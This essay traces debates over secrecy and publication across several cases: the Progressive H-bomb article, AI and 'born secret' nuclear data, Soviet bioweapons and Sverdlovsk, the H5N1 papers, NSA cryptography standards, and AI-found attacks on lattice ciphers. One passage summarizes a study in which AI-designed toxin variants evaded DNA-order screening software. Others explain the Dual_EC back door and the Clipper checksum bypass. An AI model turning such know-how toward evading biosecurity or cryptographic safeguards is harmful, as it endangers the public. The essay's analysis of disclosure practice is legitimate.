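Morland and Hansen both reached the secret without clearances, which suggests that the government could not have kept it for long. Warren answered that a gifted person can work out things that are not obvious to others. He cited the British physicist G. I. Taylor, who calculated the power of the first atomic explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine. But a country trying to build a hydrogen bomb would hire gifted people, and they would probably know much more physics than Morland did.

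Outsiders also had trouble judging the government's claims. The secretaries of state and defense both said that publishing the article would make hydrogen bombs more likely to spread, but citizens could not read it to check this claim. The case was still far more open than the Oppenheimer hearing because the magazine had its own scientists to dispute the government's evidence, though they did not settle much. Warren decided against appointing a panel of experts because he thought it would only add more opinions, and he remarked that wise and patriotic people had reached opposite conclusions.

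Still, the government's main argument was serious, because a court can lift an injunction later but cannot undo a disclosure to foreign scientists. A single finding can also matter a great deal. In 1940, at Szilard's urging, physicists in the United States voluntarily held back a paper showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made a similar measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never obtain in sufficient quantity. Quist thinks the German program might have gone quite differently if its scientists had seen the American result.

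But I would not base a general rule on that example, because the physicists were lucky as well as careful. Another American paper published that year contained a clue to plutonium, and British scientists were so annoyed that they had their embassy protest. The physicists also knew what they were withholding and planned to publish it later, whereas Morland faced an indefinite order from officials he distrusted.

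The risk of irreversible harm is a good reason for a court to pause publication while it examines the evidence, as Warren did for two and a half weeks. It is a weaker reason for a lasting ban, because a censor can imagine almost any technical fact leading to catastrophe, and the argument sets no threshold for how likely the catastrophe must be. Nobody has publicly traced a hydrogen bomb to Morland's article, although a government that had used it would probably keep that secret.

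### Could an AI model break the Atomic Energy Act?

Like Morland, an AI model can combine scattered public facts into something nobody has published. In *AI “Born Secret”?*, an analysis from Princeton University, Zhang and Henderson argue that a model whose output explains how to build a nuclear bomb may be communicating Restricted Data, even if it learned everything from public sources. They cite the government's argument in 1979 that the danger lay in "certain concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another".

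How a company releases its model could matter legally. If it keeps the model on its own computers, it can filter the answers, so perhaps only the dangerous outputs would be secret. If it publishes the model's weights (the numbers learned in training), users can run the model themselves, and filtering becomes extremely difficult. Zhang and Henderson suggest that weights from which people could retrieve nuclear secrets might themselves be born secret. In that case, publishing them could be illegal, and the company could not take them back once they were published.

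The act does not punish innocent disclosure, so the government would have to prove intent or "reason to believe" against an AI company too. Zhang and Henderson think that Warren largely assumed the editors met this standard once he had found the article dangerous, though his findings also record some other evidence, that officials had twice warned the editors before the lawsuit. AI companies often publish warnings about what their models may soon be able to do, and Zhang and Henderson suggest that a prosecutor could use these warnings to show that a company knew the risk. If so, the law would give companies a reason to say less in public about dangerous models.

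Zhang and Henderson see a "high chance" of liability for a model that assembles nuclear secrets from public sources. This seems too confident to me, because their main authority is one ruling in a case the government abandoned. They make a stronger case that the government should provide clear thresholds and guidance. A company whose staff have no clearances cannot easily tell whether its model has found a real secret or a plausible mistake. And an official who tells the company to block a particular answer may confirm that the answer is correct, which is the problem the government had with Morland. The largest companies may be able to resolve this privately with officials, but smaller ones need a formal process.

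The act could also limit what states can regulate. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have made AI developers liable in some circumstances for mass casualties from nuclear and other weapons. Zhang and Henderson warn that federal law may already bar states from regulating the nuclear part. They also wonder whether restricting information is the right approach if ordinary people can use AI to reconstruct nuclear secrets. Governments might do better to focus on the later steps needed to build a weapon.

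### A new law to classify AI research

The Atomic Energy Act covers only nuclear information, so it would not let the government classify a paper about training better AI models. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) examine whether Congress could pass a similar law for AI research. They favor restrictions on dangerous AI, which makes their account of the obstacles to such a law more persuasive.

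The executive branch could not do this on its own. Recent Supreme Court decisions require clear authorization from Congress before an agency regulates matters of great economic or political importance. Mark and Scher find no existing law that gives any agency power to classify private AI research.

Even with a new law, an order against publishing a paper would be a prior restraint, so the government would have to show direct, immediate and irreparable harm. In 1979 the government could at least point to what hydrogen bombs had done in tests. In September 2025, Mark and Scher knew of no comparable demonstration for AI, and doubted a court would accept a speculative danger, even an existential one. This standard is especially hard to meet for research, because a paper on a more efficient training method may be several steps away from any harm.

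The government might find it easier to restrict the models themselves. Mark and Scher think that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms that engineers write and discuss, but not model weights, which instruct a machine and express no idea to a reader. The Supreme Court has not settled either question. Mark and Scher also think that courts would more readily accept a licensing system for releasing models if it had clear standards, prompt decisions and a right of appeal to a court, and if the government had to justify each refusal. Morland's case went before a judge, but he had no published standard to check his article against before he wrote it.

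Mark and Scher worry that ordinary rulemaking is too slow for AI. Approval to collect information from companies can take more than 200 days by their count, and a new rule usually also needs a public comment period. They want Congress to exempt both licensing and research classification from these procedures. I think this would be a mistake for classification. The public could not read the classified papers, so the debate over which kinds of research to classify might be its only chance to object.

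Enforcement would also be difficult. Officials often avoid prosecuting people who leak secrets, because a public trial may confirm the secret or reveal more of it. In 2023 Jack Teixeira leaked Top Secret documents that spread through online chat rooms, and he later pleaded guilty. AI research is even harder to contain than nuclear research, because using it may not require rare materials.

Congress would also have to decide what the law covers. The Atomic Energy Act restricts information about the design of nuclear weapons and also about their use. Mark and Scher quote Morland, who complained in 2005 that this removed First Amendment protection from the one public policy that had ever put the nation's survival at risk. An equally broad definition of restricted information about AI could cover a paper showing that a model already in public use is unsafe.

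## Biological weapons and dangerous pathogen research

The Soviet Union hid a whole biological weapons program for about two decades. When anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. An American advisory board sought much more limited secrecy in late 2011, when it asked two journals to publish new bird flu research without the details that would help someone repeat it. Because the research was publicly known, scientists and health officials around the world could argue with the board, and it changed its recommendation about four months later.

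### A program more secret than the bomb

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons program in 1969. In April 1972 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans countries from developing, making or stockpiling such weapons but provides no inspectors to check that they comply.

The Soviet government was expanding its own program at the time. A top-secret 1971 edict gave military biotechnology high priority and ordered the creation of Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical organization (Zilinskas 2016, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*). *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, counts five military facilities and nearly 50 institutes and factories that worked on the weapons under civilian cover.

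Zilinskas explains that the Soviet biological weapons program was classified even more highly than nuclear weapons because it was about to become illegal. The Soviets could admit to owning missiles, but they could not admit that this program existed. Some of the secrecy protected dangerous recipes, but much of it protected the government from being caught breaking a treaty, which explains why it hid the program's existence as well as its methods.

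Very few officials held the special clearance required, so few could question whether the weapons were worth having. Some in the Defense Ministry who knew about the earlier program thought it was ineffective. The Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, mostly left military matters to the ministry, and a former Soviet analyst recalled "essentially no political oversight" of decisions about which forces to build.

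Supporters of the program could also claim that the Americans were cheating. Zilinskas thinks that Yefim Smirnov, the general in charge, probably argued that Washington had moved its weapons work into companies and universities instead of ending it. This was false, but American secrecy had made it easier to believe. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, from the Federation of American Scientists, describes a covert US campaign in the late 1960s that misled Moscow into thinking there was a clandestine American program. The historians Zilinskas and Milton Leitenberg call this campaign "a horrendous mistake" that may have reinforced Soviet suspicions.

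In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) describes internal documents that show how Moscow reacted. In January 1990 the Foreign Ministry proposed telling the West that the 1979 outbreak was under investigation and exchanging some information. Defense Minister Dmitri Yazov objected that this would contradict the Soviet Union's claim that it had never had biological weapons. The Foreign Ministry backed down, and two Party staff members complained that its official had "no right to disclose" such information.

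In May the American and British ambassadors protested privately. Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member who oversaw military industry, then sent the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, a very selective account of the program. Hoffman concludes that officials lied to each other as well as to the world. It is unclear how much Gorbachev already knew about the program, but like Truman's in April 1945, his briefing came from someone with a stake in his decision. That August his foreign minister told the American secretary of state, "We have no biological weapons."

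Western governments also kept quiet about the program. They raised Pasechnik's evidence only in private, which may have helped them negotiate the first visits to Soviet facilities. The visits took place in January 1991 and left the visitors more suspicious.

### Why the meat story seemed plausible

In April 1979, people in the south of Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), a city of 1.2 million in the Urals, began dying of anthrax. Anthrax is a livestock disease that people can catch from infected animals or meat, or by breathing in spores. Émigré and Western newspapers reported the outbreak early in 1980, and the US embassy asked Moscow for an explanation that March. The Soviets replied that people had eaten infected meat sold illegally. The National Security Archive cites an article, "A Germ of Lying", in which the Soviet news agency Tass accused Washington of using the deaths to stir up the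 arms race.

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had advised the US government on the outbreak, found the Soviet story plausible. He explained why in *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1988), after Soviet doctors had toured the United States with a detailed account. The doctors described 96 cases and 64 deaths, and traced the infection to a batch of bone meal that a local plant had not sterilized properly before farmers fed it to their animals. They also reported finding contaminated meat in patients' refrigerators and showed autopsy photographs of victims with damaged intestines.

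Much of this fitted what scientists already knew. The Sverdlovsk region had recorded 35 outbreaks among animals between 1956 and 1968, and in 1927 sausage had probably killed 27 people in another Soviet city. Doctors cannot easily tell from symptoms alone whether a patient ate anthrax or inhaled it. Most of the American evidence was classified, so it did not help outsiders. The US government had also accused the Soviets of toxin warfare in Southeast Asia, and the journal that published Meselson's article called the evidence for that charge "largely discredited".

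American intelligence officials had better arguments than they made in public. In a secret memo, *Soviet Explanations of 1979 Anthrax Outbreak* (1988), David Einsel, a general on the National Intelligence Council, conceded that the Soviet explanation of bad meat was plausible but listed several oddities. Two-thirds of the patients were men, nearly all were adults, and no household had more than one case. This pattern fits exposure at work better than families sharing bad meat.

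These figures came from the Soviets' own account, so officials could have published the argument without exposing a spy. But Einsel thought the government could add little to a 1986 Pentagon pamphlet. The pamphlet claimed as much as 10 kilograms of spores had escaped, and repeated reports of hundreds of deaths and of the military taking total control. It correctly blamed an airborne leak from a military laboratory, but later evidence contradicted many of its details. Outsiders had to choose between this account, which they could not check, and a detailed Soviet lie.

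### How scientists traced the source

In 1990 Russian journalists began to question the claim that meat had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. Boris Yeltsin, who had been the region's Party chief during the outbreak, ordered an inquiry after he became Russia's president. In May 1992 a newspaper quoted him as saying that the KGB had admitted that "our military developments were the cause". He gave no details, and the head of his disarmament committee later expressed doubt.

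That September, the US, UK and Russian governments issued a joint statement in which Russia said it had ended offensive research and halved the staff of its military biological programs. The Independent's *Russia broke germ weapons ban* reports that Grigory Berdennikov, the deputy foreign minister, admitted more plainly that activities the treaty banned had continued until March 1992.

Meselson had kept asking to visit Sverdlovsk, and he and his colleagues finally went in June 1992 and again in August 1993. Local officials told them that the KGB had confiscated the hospital records. Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, therefore had to reconstruct the outbreak from other sources:

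- a list of 68 dead, which the Russian government had compiled from KGB records in order to compensate their families
- interviews about 43 of the people on that list and nine survivors
- names and dates on graves in the part of a cemetery set aside for anthrax victims
- pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies
- hospital lists, and the full case histories of five survivors.

The investigators identified 77 patients, 66 of whom had died. They knew both the home and the workplace of 66 patients (not the same 66 who had died), and mapped where each had probably been during the day in the first week of April. Sixty of these locations were in a narrow strip about four kilometers long, running from a military laboratory called Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Livestock had died in six villages farther along the same line, up to 50 kilometers away.

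The researchers then worked out the date of the release. Five patients who lived and worked outside the strip had attended army reserve classes inside it, starting on Monday, April 2. Airport weather records showed that, between the start of the classes and the first illnesses, the wind had blown along the strip only on that Monday. Meselson and colleagues concluded that spores had escaped from Compound 19 that day. They estimated the amount released at between a few milligrams and nearly a gram, far below the Pentagon's upper figure.

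Autopsy evidence supported the same conclusion. Meselson (1993), in *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic*, had already reported that the victims had inhaled the spores. The map did not explain why nobody under 24 had caught the inhaled form, and it could not show what the laboratory had been doing or what had caused the leak. Military officials said they had been developing a vaccine. The best evidence of a weapons program came from the defectors and Russia's admissions.

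The cover story may have increased the number of deaths. Patients most often fell ill nine or ten days after April 2, but doctors did not confirm anthrax until April 11. If the laboratory knew about the leak, a prompt warning would have given doctors about a week to hand out antibiotics before most people became sick. Health officials treated patients' families and vaccinated tens of thousands of people, but they also spent time burning meat and shooting stray dogs.

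The Russian government later retreated from its admissions. Zilinskas writes that after Vladimir Putin became president, senior officials again claimed that the Soviet program had been purely defensive. The military institutes remained closed to outsiders.

### Two papers on bird flu

H5N1, a bird flu virus, rarely infects people but often kills those it infects. In 2011 two laboratories, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, each produced a form that could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use to study how flu might spread among humans. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*. The results suggested that the virus might be able to cause a human pandemic, which had been uncertain, but publishing the details might also enable a malicious reader to copy the work. This was an information hazard, a risk that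 arises from spreading true information.

The US government sought advice from the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts. In December the board recommended publishing the main findings without certain details. CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* notes that this advice was not binding, but the National Institutes of Health, which had funded both studies, agreed with it and the journals delayed publication. The Hindu's *Lab-created H5N1 viruses removed natural barriers* (2012) reports that board members defended the decision in print.

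At a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012, the authors presented unpublished data and clarified their results. MDedge reported that the participants supported full publication. The authors revised their papers, and the American board met again on March 29 and 30. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and a 12–6 vote to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further changes.

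The members disagreed mainly about whether Fouchier's viruses were both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air between ferrets. The majority did not think the mutations had produced such a virus, so they saw little risk of misuse in the near term. The minority thought the viruses spread through the air and appeared to be as dangerous as the original strain, and they called the paper "immediately and directly enabling".

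The two groups also disagreed about the benefits. The majority hoped that knowing the mutations would help health officials recognize dangerous strains in birds and other animals. The minority replied that viruses in nature might evolve differently and that existing surveillance was too slow to catch a pandemic strain in time. It also worried that officials would watch for the laboratory mutations and overlook more important ones.

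Outsiders could not fully judge the reversal because the board met in private, heard a classified briefing and considered unpublished data on the spread of the virus. But it published the vote and the minority's reasons, so readers could see where its members disagreed. The health secretary accepted the board's advice on April 20, and both papers were in print by the end of June.

### No way to share with only some people

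The board had wanted to withhold the details from the general public but share them with the scientists and health officials who needed them. No system existed for doing this. Under a 1985 presidential directive, the government was supposed to restrict federally funded basic research only by classifying it. But classification would have kept the details from most of the foreign researchers who monitored bird flu.

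This probably strengthened the case for publication. The majority feared that the United States would seem to be hiding useful health information from countries where the virus was common, and that those countries would then cooperate less. The minority also cared about cooperation, and the whole board agreed that the government urgently needed a secure way to share sensitive findings, though it acknowledged that this would raise difficult legal questions.

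The board had also become involved too late. The National Institutes of Health had paid for the experiments, and both laboratories had finished them before anyone asked the board whether the results were safe to publish. A government worried about a finding can do more before the work begins, when it can still change the experiment or decline to fund it.

### Publishing the conclusion and restricting the data

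In 2025 a group of researchers tried something close to what the board had asked for. They were studying companies that make DNA to order, many of which use software to check orders for sequences linked to dangerous proteins. According to The Tech (2025), Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and two colleagues used AI in 2023 to design altered versions of a known toxin. Almost all of these versions got past the software at four companies.

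When Horvitz's group took this work to a workshop that October, Greg McKelvey, the biosecurity lead of the White House's National Security Council, advised them that they probably should not distribute their paper. Over the next two years, the group worked with DNA companies and other specialists to fix the weakness. Researchers often handle flaws in ordinary software in a similar way, warning the maker privately and publishing after a fix is ready.

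Their study appeared in *Science* on October 2, 2025. According to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*, it covered more than 75,000 AI-designed variants of hazardous proteins, and the updated software still missed a small fraction of them. The researchers disclosed the weakness and how well the repair worked, but they placed the most sensitive data and code under managed access, which means people must apply to see them.

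The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit in Geneva, handles the applications. Applicants must give their identity, employer and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts decides whether they have a legitimate reason to see the material. Successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise not to disclose the material. The material is divided into levels by risk, and the rules allow it to be released later and allow another organization to take over if IBBIS closes.

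This is much narrower than hiding the whole study. A company that sells DNA knows it should update its software, and voters know the earlier checks had a serious gap. Another laboratory can also apply for the data and test the study's claims, which would have been impossible if the data had been deleted.

But the arrangement gives power to a small group. Eric Horvitz's *The Paraphrase Project* lists Tessa Alexanian, who worked for IBBIS, among the paper's 12 authors, so IBBIS was controlling access to data behind a paper that one of its own staff had helped write. She may have had no say over individual requests, but a critic of the study would have good reason to want an independent appeal. The Freedom of Information Act would not help, because IBBIS is not a federal agency. Researchers at little-known institutions may also find it harder to prove that they are legitimate, which would raise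 the 2012 board's concern about international cooperation again.

Other critics thought the study made DNA screening look more reliable than it was. Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, considered the test too easy and objected that the updated software still failed too often. Another scientist, in comments collected by the Science Media Centre, pointed out that screening looks for known proteins of concern, while future software may need to recognize dangerous proteins that nobody has seen before.

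The size of the danger was also uncertain, because the 2025 study was done entirely on computers. An altered protein may get past the software but no longer work. Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues later tested this in the laboratory with harmless stand-ins, in *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*. A committee can use such experiments to judge whether it still needs to restrict the data, and nobody has to make a toxin.

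### United States policy since the H5N1 dispute

The US government issued its first general policy on such research on March 29, 2012, while the board was reconsidering the H5N1 papers. It required agencies to check whether certain research they funded could be misused, before and during the work. From 2014 to 2017 the government paused new funding for some experiments that could make flu and certain other viruses more dangerous, and then set up a review panel within the health department.

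The panel's own secrecy soon drew criticism. In early 2019 reporters learned that it had approved government funding for further H5N1 experiments at Fouchier's and Kawaoka's laboratories. The department would not publish the reviews, saying they contained proprietary information, although the government had allowed the 2012 papers to be published. Tom Inglesby and Marc Lipsitch, two public health researchers who had long criticized such experiments, argued that the public deserved to see why officials considered them worth the risk.

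A broader policy, issued in 2024, was due to take effect in May 2025. On May 5, President Trump ordered his science office to replace it within 120 days, but the deadline passed without a replacement. The order told agencies to suspend funding in the meantime for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which it defined as work that could cause serious harm by making a disease agent more infectious or more deadly. It also ended federal funding for such research in China, Iran and other countries with inadequate oversight. Finally, the order called for a revised federal framework for screening DNA purchases, which mattered because no federal law required every seller to screen them.

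Trump's order also asked for more openness about which dangerous experiments exist. Institutions that receive federal money would have to report such research, even when it was funded by someone else, and the government would publish information about the projects. Officials could still withhold material to protect national security or legitimate intellectual property, and the order let them decide how broadly to apply those exceptions.

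## The National Security Agency and cryptography, 1977–2026

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. Banks, hospitals, armies, spies and criminals all rely on it. The US National Security Agency (NSA) breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. When its mathematicians find a flaw in a widely used cipher, the agency can help to repair it or keep quiet and exploit it. Outsiders have often had to guess whether a flaw existed at all and whether the agency wanted it fixed, whereas in the dispute over the bird flu papers they knew roughly what the experiments had found.

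### Letters, secrecy orders and voluntary review

Until the 1970s, hardly anyone outside government did serious research on ciphers. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford University, published a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key over a tapped line. The next year Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, at MIT, devised RSA, an encryption scheme that an attacker could break by finding the two prime factors of a very large number. British government mathematicians had found both ideas a few years earlier, but the government did not disclose this until 1997, when the academics' versions were already in use all over the world.

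In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which was about to hold a conference with several papers on cryptography. He warned that sharing the papers with foreigners without a license might violate American export rules, which treated ciphers as munitions. He did not mention that he worked for the NSA, but a reporter for *Science* soon found out. The agency said he had acted on his own, and a Senate inquiry accepted this.

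The letter still had an effect. Stanford's lawyer thought the university could defend a professor more easily than a student, so Hellman presented his students' papers for them. The MIT group, which had promised a copy of the RSA paper to anyone who sent a stamped envelope, held back thousands of copies for months while lawyers studied the rules. In May 1978 the Justice Department's lawyers advised the White House that requiring licenses for private researchers' ideas was an unconstitutional prior restraint, but the government kept the rules.

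The agency also used patent law to restrict cryptography. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office can order an inventor to keep an invention secret if a defense agency says that disclosing it would harm national security. In the spring of 1978, at the NSA's request, the office sent such orders to George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee who had designed a cipher device, and to Carl Nicolai, who had invented a cheap voice scrambler with some friends in Seattle. Both faced up to two years in prison if they discussed their work. They went to the press, and the government lifted Davida's order in June and Nicolai's in October. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, later called Davida's order a mistake but defended Nicolai's as a well-meant attempt to preserve restrictions that had already broken down.

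Inman wanted a way to see cryptography papers before they were published, since ciphers had nothing like the "born secret" rule for nuclear data. The American Council on Education set up a study group that included Hellman, Davida and the NSA's chief lawyer. In 1981 the group recommended that researchers voluntarily send their papers to the agency before publication. The agency could ask for changes, which authors would be free to refuse.

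Davida dissented, arguing that restraints would damage computer science well beyond cryptography, that businesses also needed good ciphers, and that the NSA could do its job best by staying ahead of everyone else. He also had reason to distrust the reviewers, who had tried to silence him three years earlier. The arrangement was mild, but it gave the NSA an early look at new academic work, including any ideas that might help it break codes. An author who received an objection could not always learn the reason for it.

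It also depended on everyone cooperating. In 1989 Xerox dropped plans to publish a paper describing ciphers by Ralph Merkle, one of Hellman's former students, reportedly because the NSA had objected. Somebody passed the paper to John Gilmore, a programmer, who put it online.

### The Clipper chip and the Bernstein case

By the early 1990s the agency could no longer keep strong ciphers out of private hands, so the government tried to introduce one that it could still decrypt. In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which the NSA had designed to encrypt telephone calls with a classified cipher called Skipjack. Two government agencies would each hold half of a spare key for every chip, and investigators with legal authority to tap a call could ask for both halves.

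For this to work, each chip had to send a 128-bit block of data that identified it and contained an encrypted copy of the key for that call. The receiving chip checked a 16-bit checksum in the block and refused to work if the checksum was wrong. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, pointed out that 16 bits allow only 65,536 possible checksums. He could try random blocks until one passed, which took about 42 minutes on average, and send that block instead of the real one. The user could then make calls encrypted with a cipher that the NSA considered strong, and investigators could not use the spare keys to decrypt them.

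Five outside experts had examined Skipjack in secret the year before and found it sound. But their published report covered only the cipher, and the flaw Blaze found was in the system for recovering keys. Few people bought the phones, partly because buyers had to trust a cipher they couldn't inspect and a government that kept copies of their keys.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish a cipher called Snuffle and its source code. The State Department told him he would need an arms export license. He sued in 1995, and a federal judge, Marilyn Hall Patel, ruled that source code is speech and that the licensing rules were a prior restraint. A panel of the appeals court agreed, 2–1, in May 1999. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but in January 2000 the government relaxed the export rules. As in the *Progressive* case, the government gave way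 before a higher court could settle the constitutional question.

The export rules did lasting damage. For years American companies shipped deliberately weak encryption to foreign customers. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick many websites into using this encryption, because software still supported it long after anyone needed it.

### A committee that saw the secrets

Officials defending Clipper and the export rules often suggested that critics would change their minds if they knew what officials knew. Congress asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to examine this claim. In *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), the council's committee reported that 13 of its 16 members had obtained clearances and heard classified briefings. Those 13 concluded that the country could reasonably debate cryptography policy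 without classified information, and that the secret details were not essential to understanding the existing policy or deciding in outline how it should change.

The committee accepted that wider encryption would make intelligence and police work harder, but concluded that the advantages outweighed the disadvantages. It recommended looser export controls and no legal limits on encryption inside the United States.

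This is about the best evidence available on whether secret facts would change the public argument, because it comes from people who had seen the secrets and did not work for the agency. But the finding concerned policy questions, such as whether police should hold spare keys, which a citizen can decide without reading a classified file. Someone judging whether a particular cipher contains a hidden weakness might need the agency's secrets to get the right answer.

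### A stronger cipher and a suspicious generator

In the mid-1970s the National Bureau of Standards adopted an IBM cipher as a federal standard, the Data Encryption Standard (DES). The NSA had advised on the design. Critics noticed that the key was only 56 bits long, although an earlier IBM cipher had used 128. They also noticed that nobody would explain the choice of the S-boxes, the lookup tables that do most of the scrambling. Many people suspected that the agency had hidden a weakness in the tables.

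Critics were wrong about the tables in DES, known as S-boxes. Around 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, in which an attacker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and works out the key from how the differences spread. It broke several other ciphers easily, but DES resisted it surprisingly well. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, who had worked on the design at IBM, explained that IBM's team had known about the attack in 1974 and had chosen the S-boxes to defeat it. After talking to the NSA, the team kept quiet, because publishing the reasons would have revealed a powerful way of breaking other people's ciphers.

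Coppersmith's account gives IBM much of the credit, while a declassified NSA history says the agency helped strengthen the tables. The same history confirms that the critics were right about the key, as the agency had wanted 48 bits and IBM settled on 56 as a compromise. A 56-bit key has about 72 quadrillion possible values, and in 1977 Diffie and Hellman estimated that a $20 million machine could try them all in about a day. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a key in 56 hours.

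Three decades after DES, the agency influenced another standard. Ciphers need random numbers to make keys, and in 2006 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), formerly the Bureau of Standards, approved four random number generators. One of these, Dual_EC, was slow and slightly biased, so there was little apparent reason to use it. It relied on two fixed points on a mathematical curve, *P* and *Q*, which the NSA had supplied without showing how it chose them.

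At each step the generator holds a secret number *s*. It publishes most of the point *sQ* as its "random" output and uses the point *sP* to make its next secret number. This is safe as long as nobody knows how *P* and *Q* are related. But someone who chose them so that *P* = *dQ*, and kept *d*, could take one output, guess the 16 missing bits to recover *sQ*, and multiply by *d* to get *sP*. They could then work out the generator's next secret number and predict everything that followed, including encryption keys.

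Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft described this publicly in 2007. They could prove that a back door was possible, but not that anybody had *d*, and they did not accuse the agency. Companies continued to use the generator. In September 2013, newspapers reported that documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, described a program to weaken commercial encryption and indicated that the agency had effectively written the standard. NIST advised people to stop using Dual_EC and later withdrew it. Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make Dual_EC the default in one of its products. RSA denied ever knowingly weakening its products.

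The NSA has never admitted to putting a back door in Dual_EC. Michael Wertheimer, then its research director, said only that its continued support for the generator after 2007 was regrettable. Most cryptographers think the back door was deliberate, and an attack on Juniper Networks suggests why it was reckless. Juniper used Dual_EC in its firewalls with its own choice of *Q*. In 2012 intruders broke into its code and replaced *Q* with another point, presumably one whose *d* they knew, and nobody noticed for three years.

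DES and Dual_EC looked much alike from the outside, because the NSA had helped to shape both standards and would not explain a crucial choice in either. Experts were wrong to suspect the S-boxes in DES, but their later suspicions about the two points in Dual_EC were probably right. They needed about 15 years to learn the truth about the S-boxes, and about seven years and a leak to learn most of the truth about Dual_EC. An agency that had only ever strengthened other people's ciphers could reasonably ask for trust while keeping its reasons secret, but this became much harder for the NSA after 2013.

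### Anthropic's lattice papers

The ciphers at issue in 2026 were designed to resist attacks by quantum computers, which use the physics of very small particles to do some calculations far faster than ordinary machines. Public-key schemes such as RSA let strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret. *Prepping for post-quantum* (Patton and Schwabe, 2025) explains that a large enough quantum computer could break all the public-key schemes then in general use. Nobody has built such a machine, but NIST published standards for replacement schemes in 2024 to prepare for one.

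Two of the new standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures, depend on lattices. A lattice is a regular grid of points, and to break the standards an attacker must, roughly, find the grid point closest to a given spot. This is easy on a sheet of paper but seems extremely hard in hundreds of dimensions. Both standards use "structured" lattices, whose extra algebraic pattern makes the ciphers faster but might help an attacker.

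By the summer, AI models had begun finding flaws in this field. In July, Anthropic reported that its Mythos Preview model had spent 60 hours improving the best known attack on HAWK, a candidate signature scheme, effectively halving its key strength. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. According to the newsletter qtonicquantum, Anthropic told the designers in June and coordinated the release with them, and they withdrew the scheme about 17 hours after the attack became public. Anthropic also published an improved attack on a weakened version of AES, the cipher that replaced DES. Coin Insider's *CIRG Launch Sparks AI Cryptography Speculation* reports that Claude developed that attack in about a week, and that two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident it was right.

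On November 30 Anthropic released four theoretical papers on lattices, based on work by unreleased Claude models. The most important one described a quantum method that solves some of the problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA "asymptotically" faster, meaning faster once the keys are large enough. At the key sizes in use, it is far slower than older attacks. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* explains that the attack lowered Anthropic's long-term confidence in structured lattices, while the other three papers raised its confidence in unstructured ones.

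A new body, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, assessed the attack. Its members are 21 researchers from universities and companies who serve in a personal capacity. Anthropic had shown drafts to several of them and to the government. The group estimated that breaking today's standards this way would take at least a 302-digit number of quantum operations, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026). It also found that enlarging the keys in a certain way would add much less protection against quantum computers than engineers had expected. It advised everyone to keep moving to the new standards, preferably combined with ciphers built on different mathematics, and it expected someone to improve the attack soon.

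Outsiders could check all of this once the papers were public, but speculation spread in the days before. On November 29 an Anthropic engineer, Steve Weis, posted a link to the group's website, and by midday the post had more than 1.9 million views, according to The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026). Many people assumed that the company had broken something important, although Weis said he was not announcing anything. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had seen a draft, publicly assured people Bitcoin and Ethereum were safe. In The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), he asks why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" and left it to "random folks like me" to calm it.

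### Two statements on December 2

Two days after the papers appeared, the NSA announced that AI companies had disclosed recent discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems in use. It said these discoveries, together with existing concerns about quantum computing, were a "significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, and told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to immediately speed up their move to the new standards.

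The same day, the NSA issued a joint statement with the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect civilian networks. The three offices said that, in their current assessment, recent advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography in use. They reached this view in consultation with the companies.

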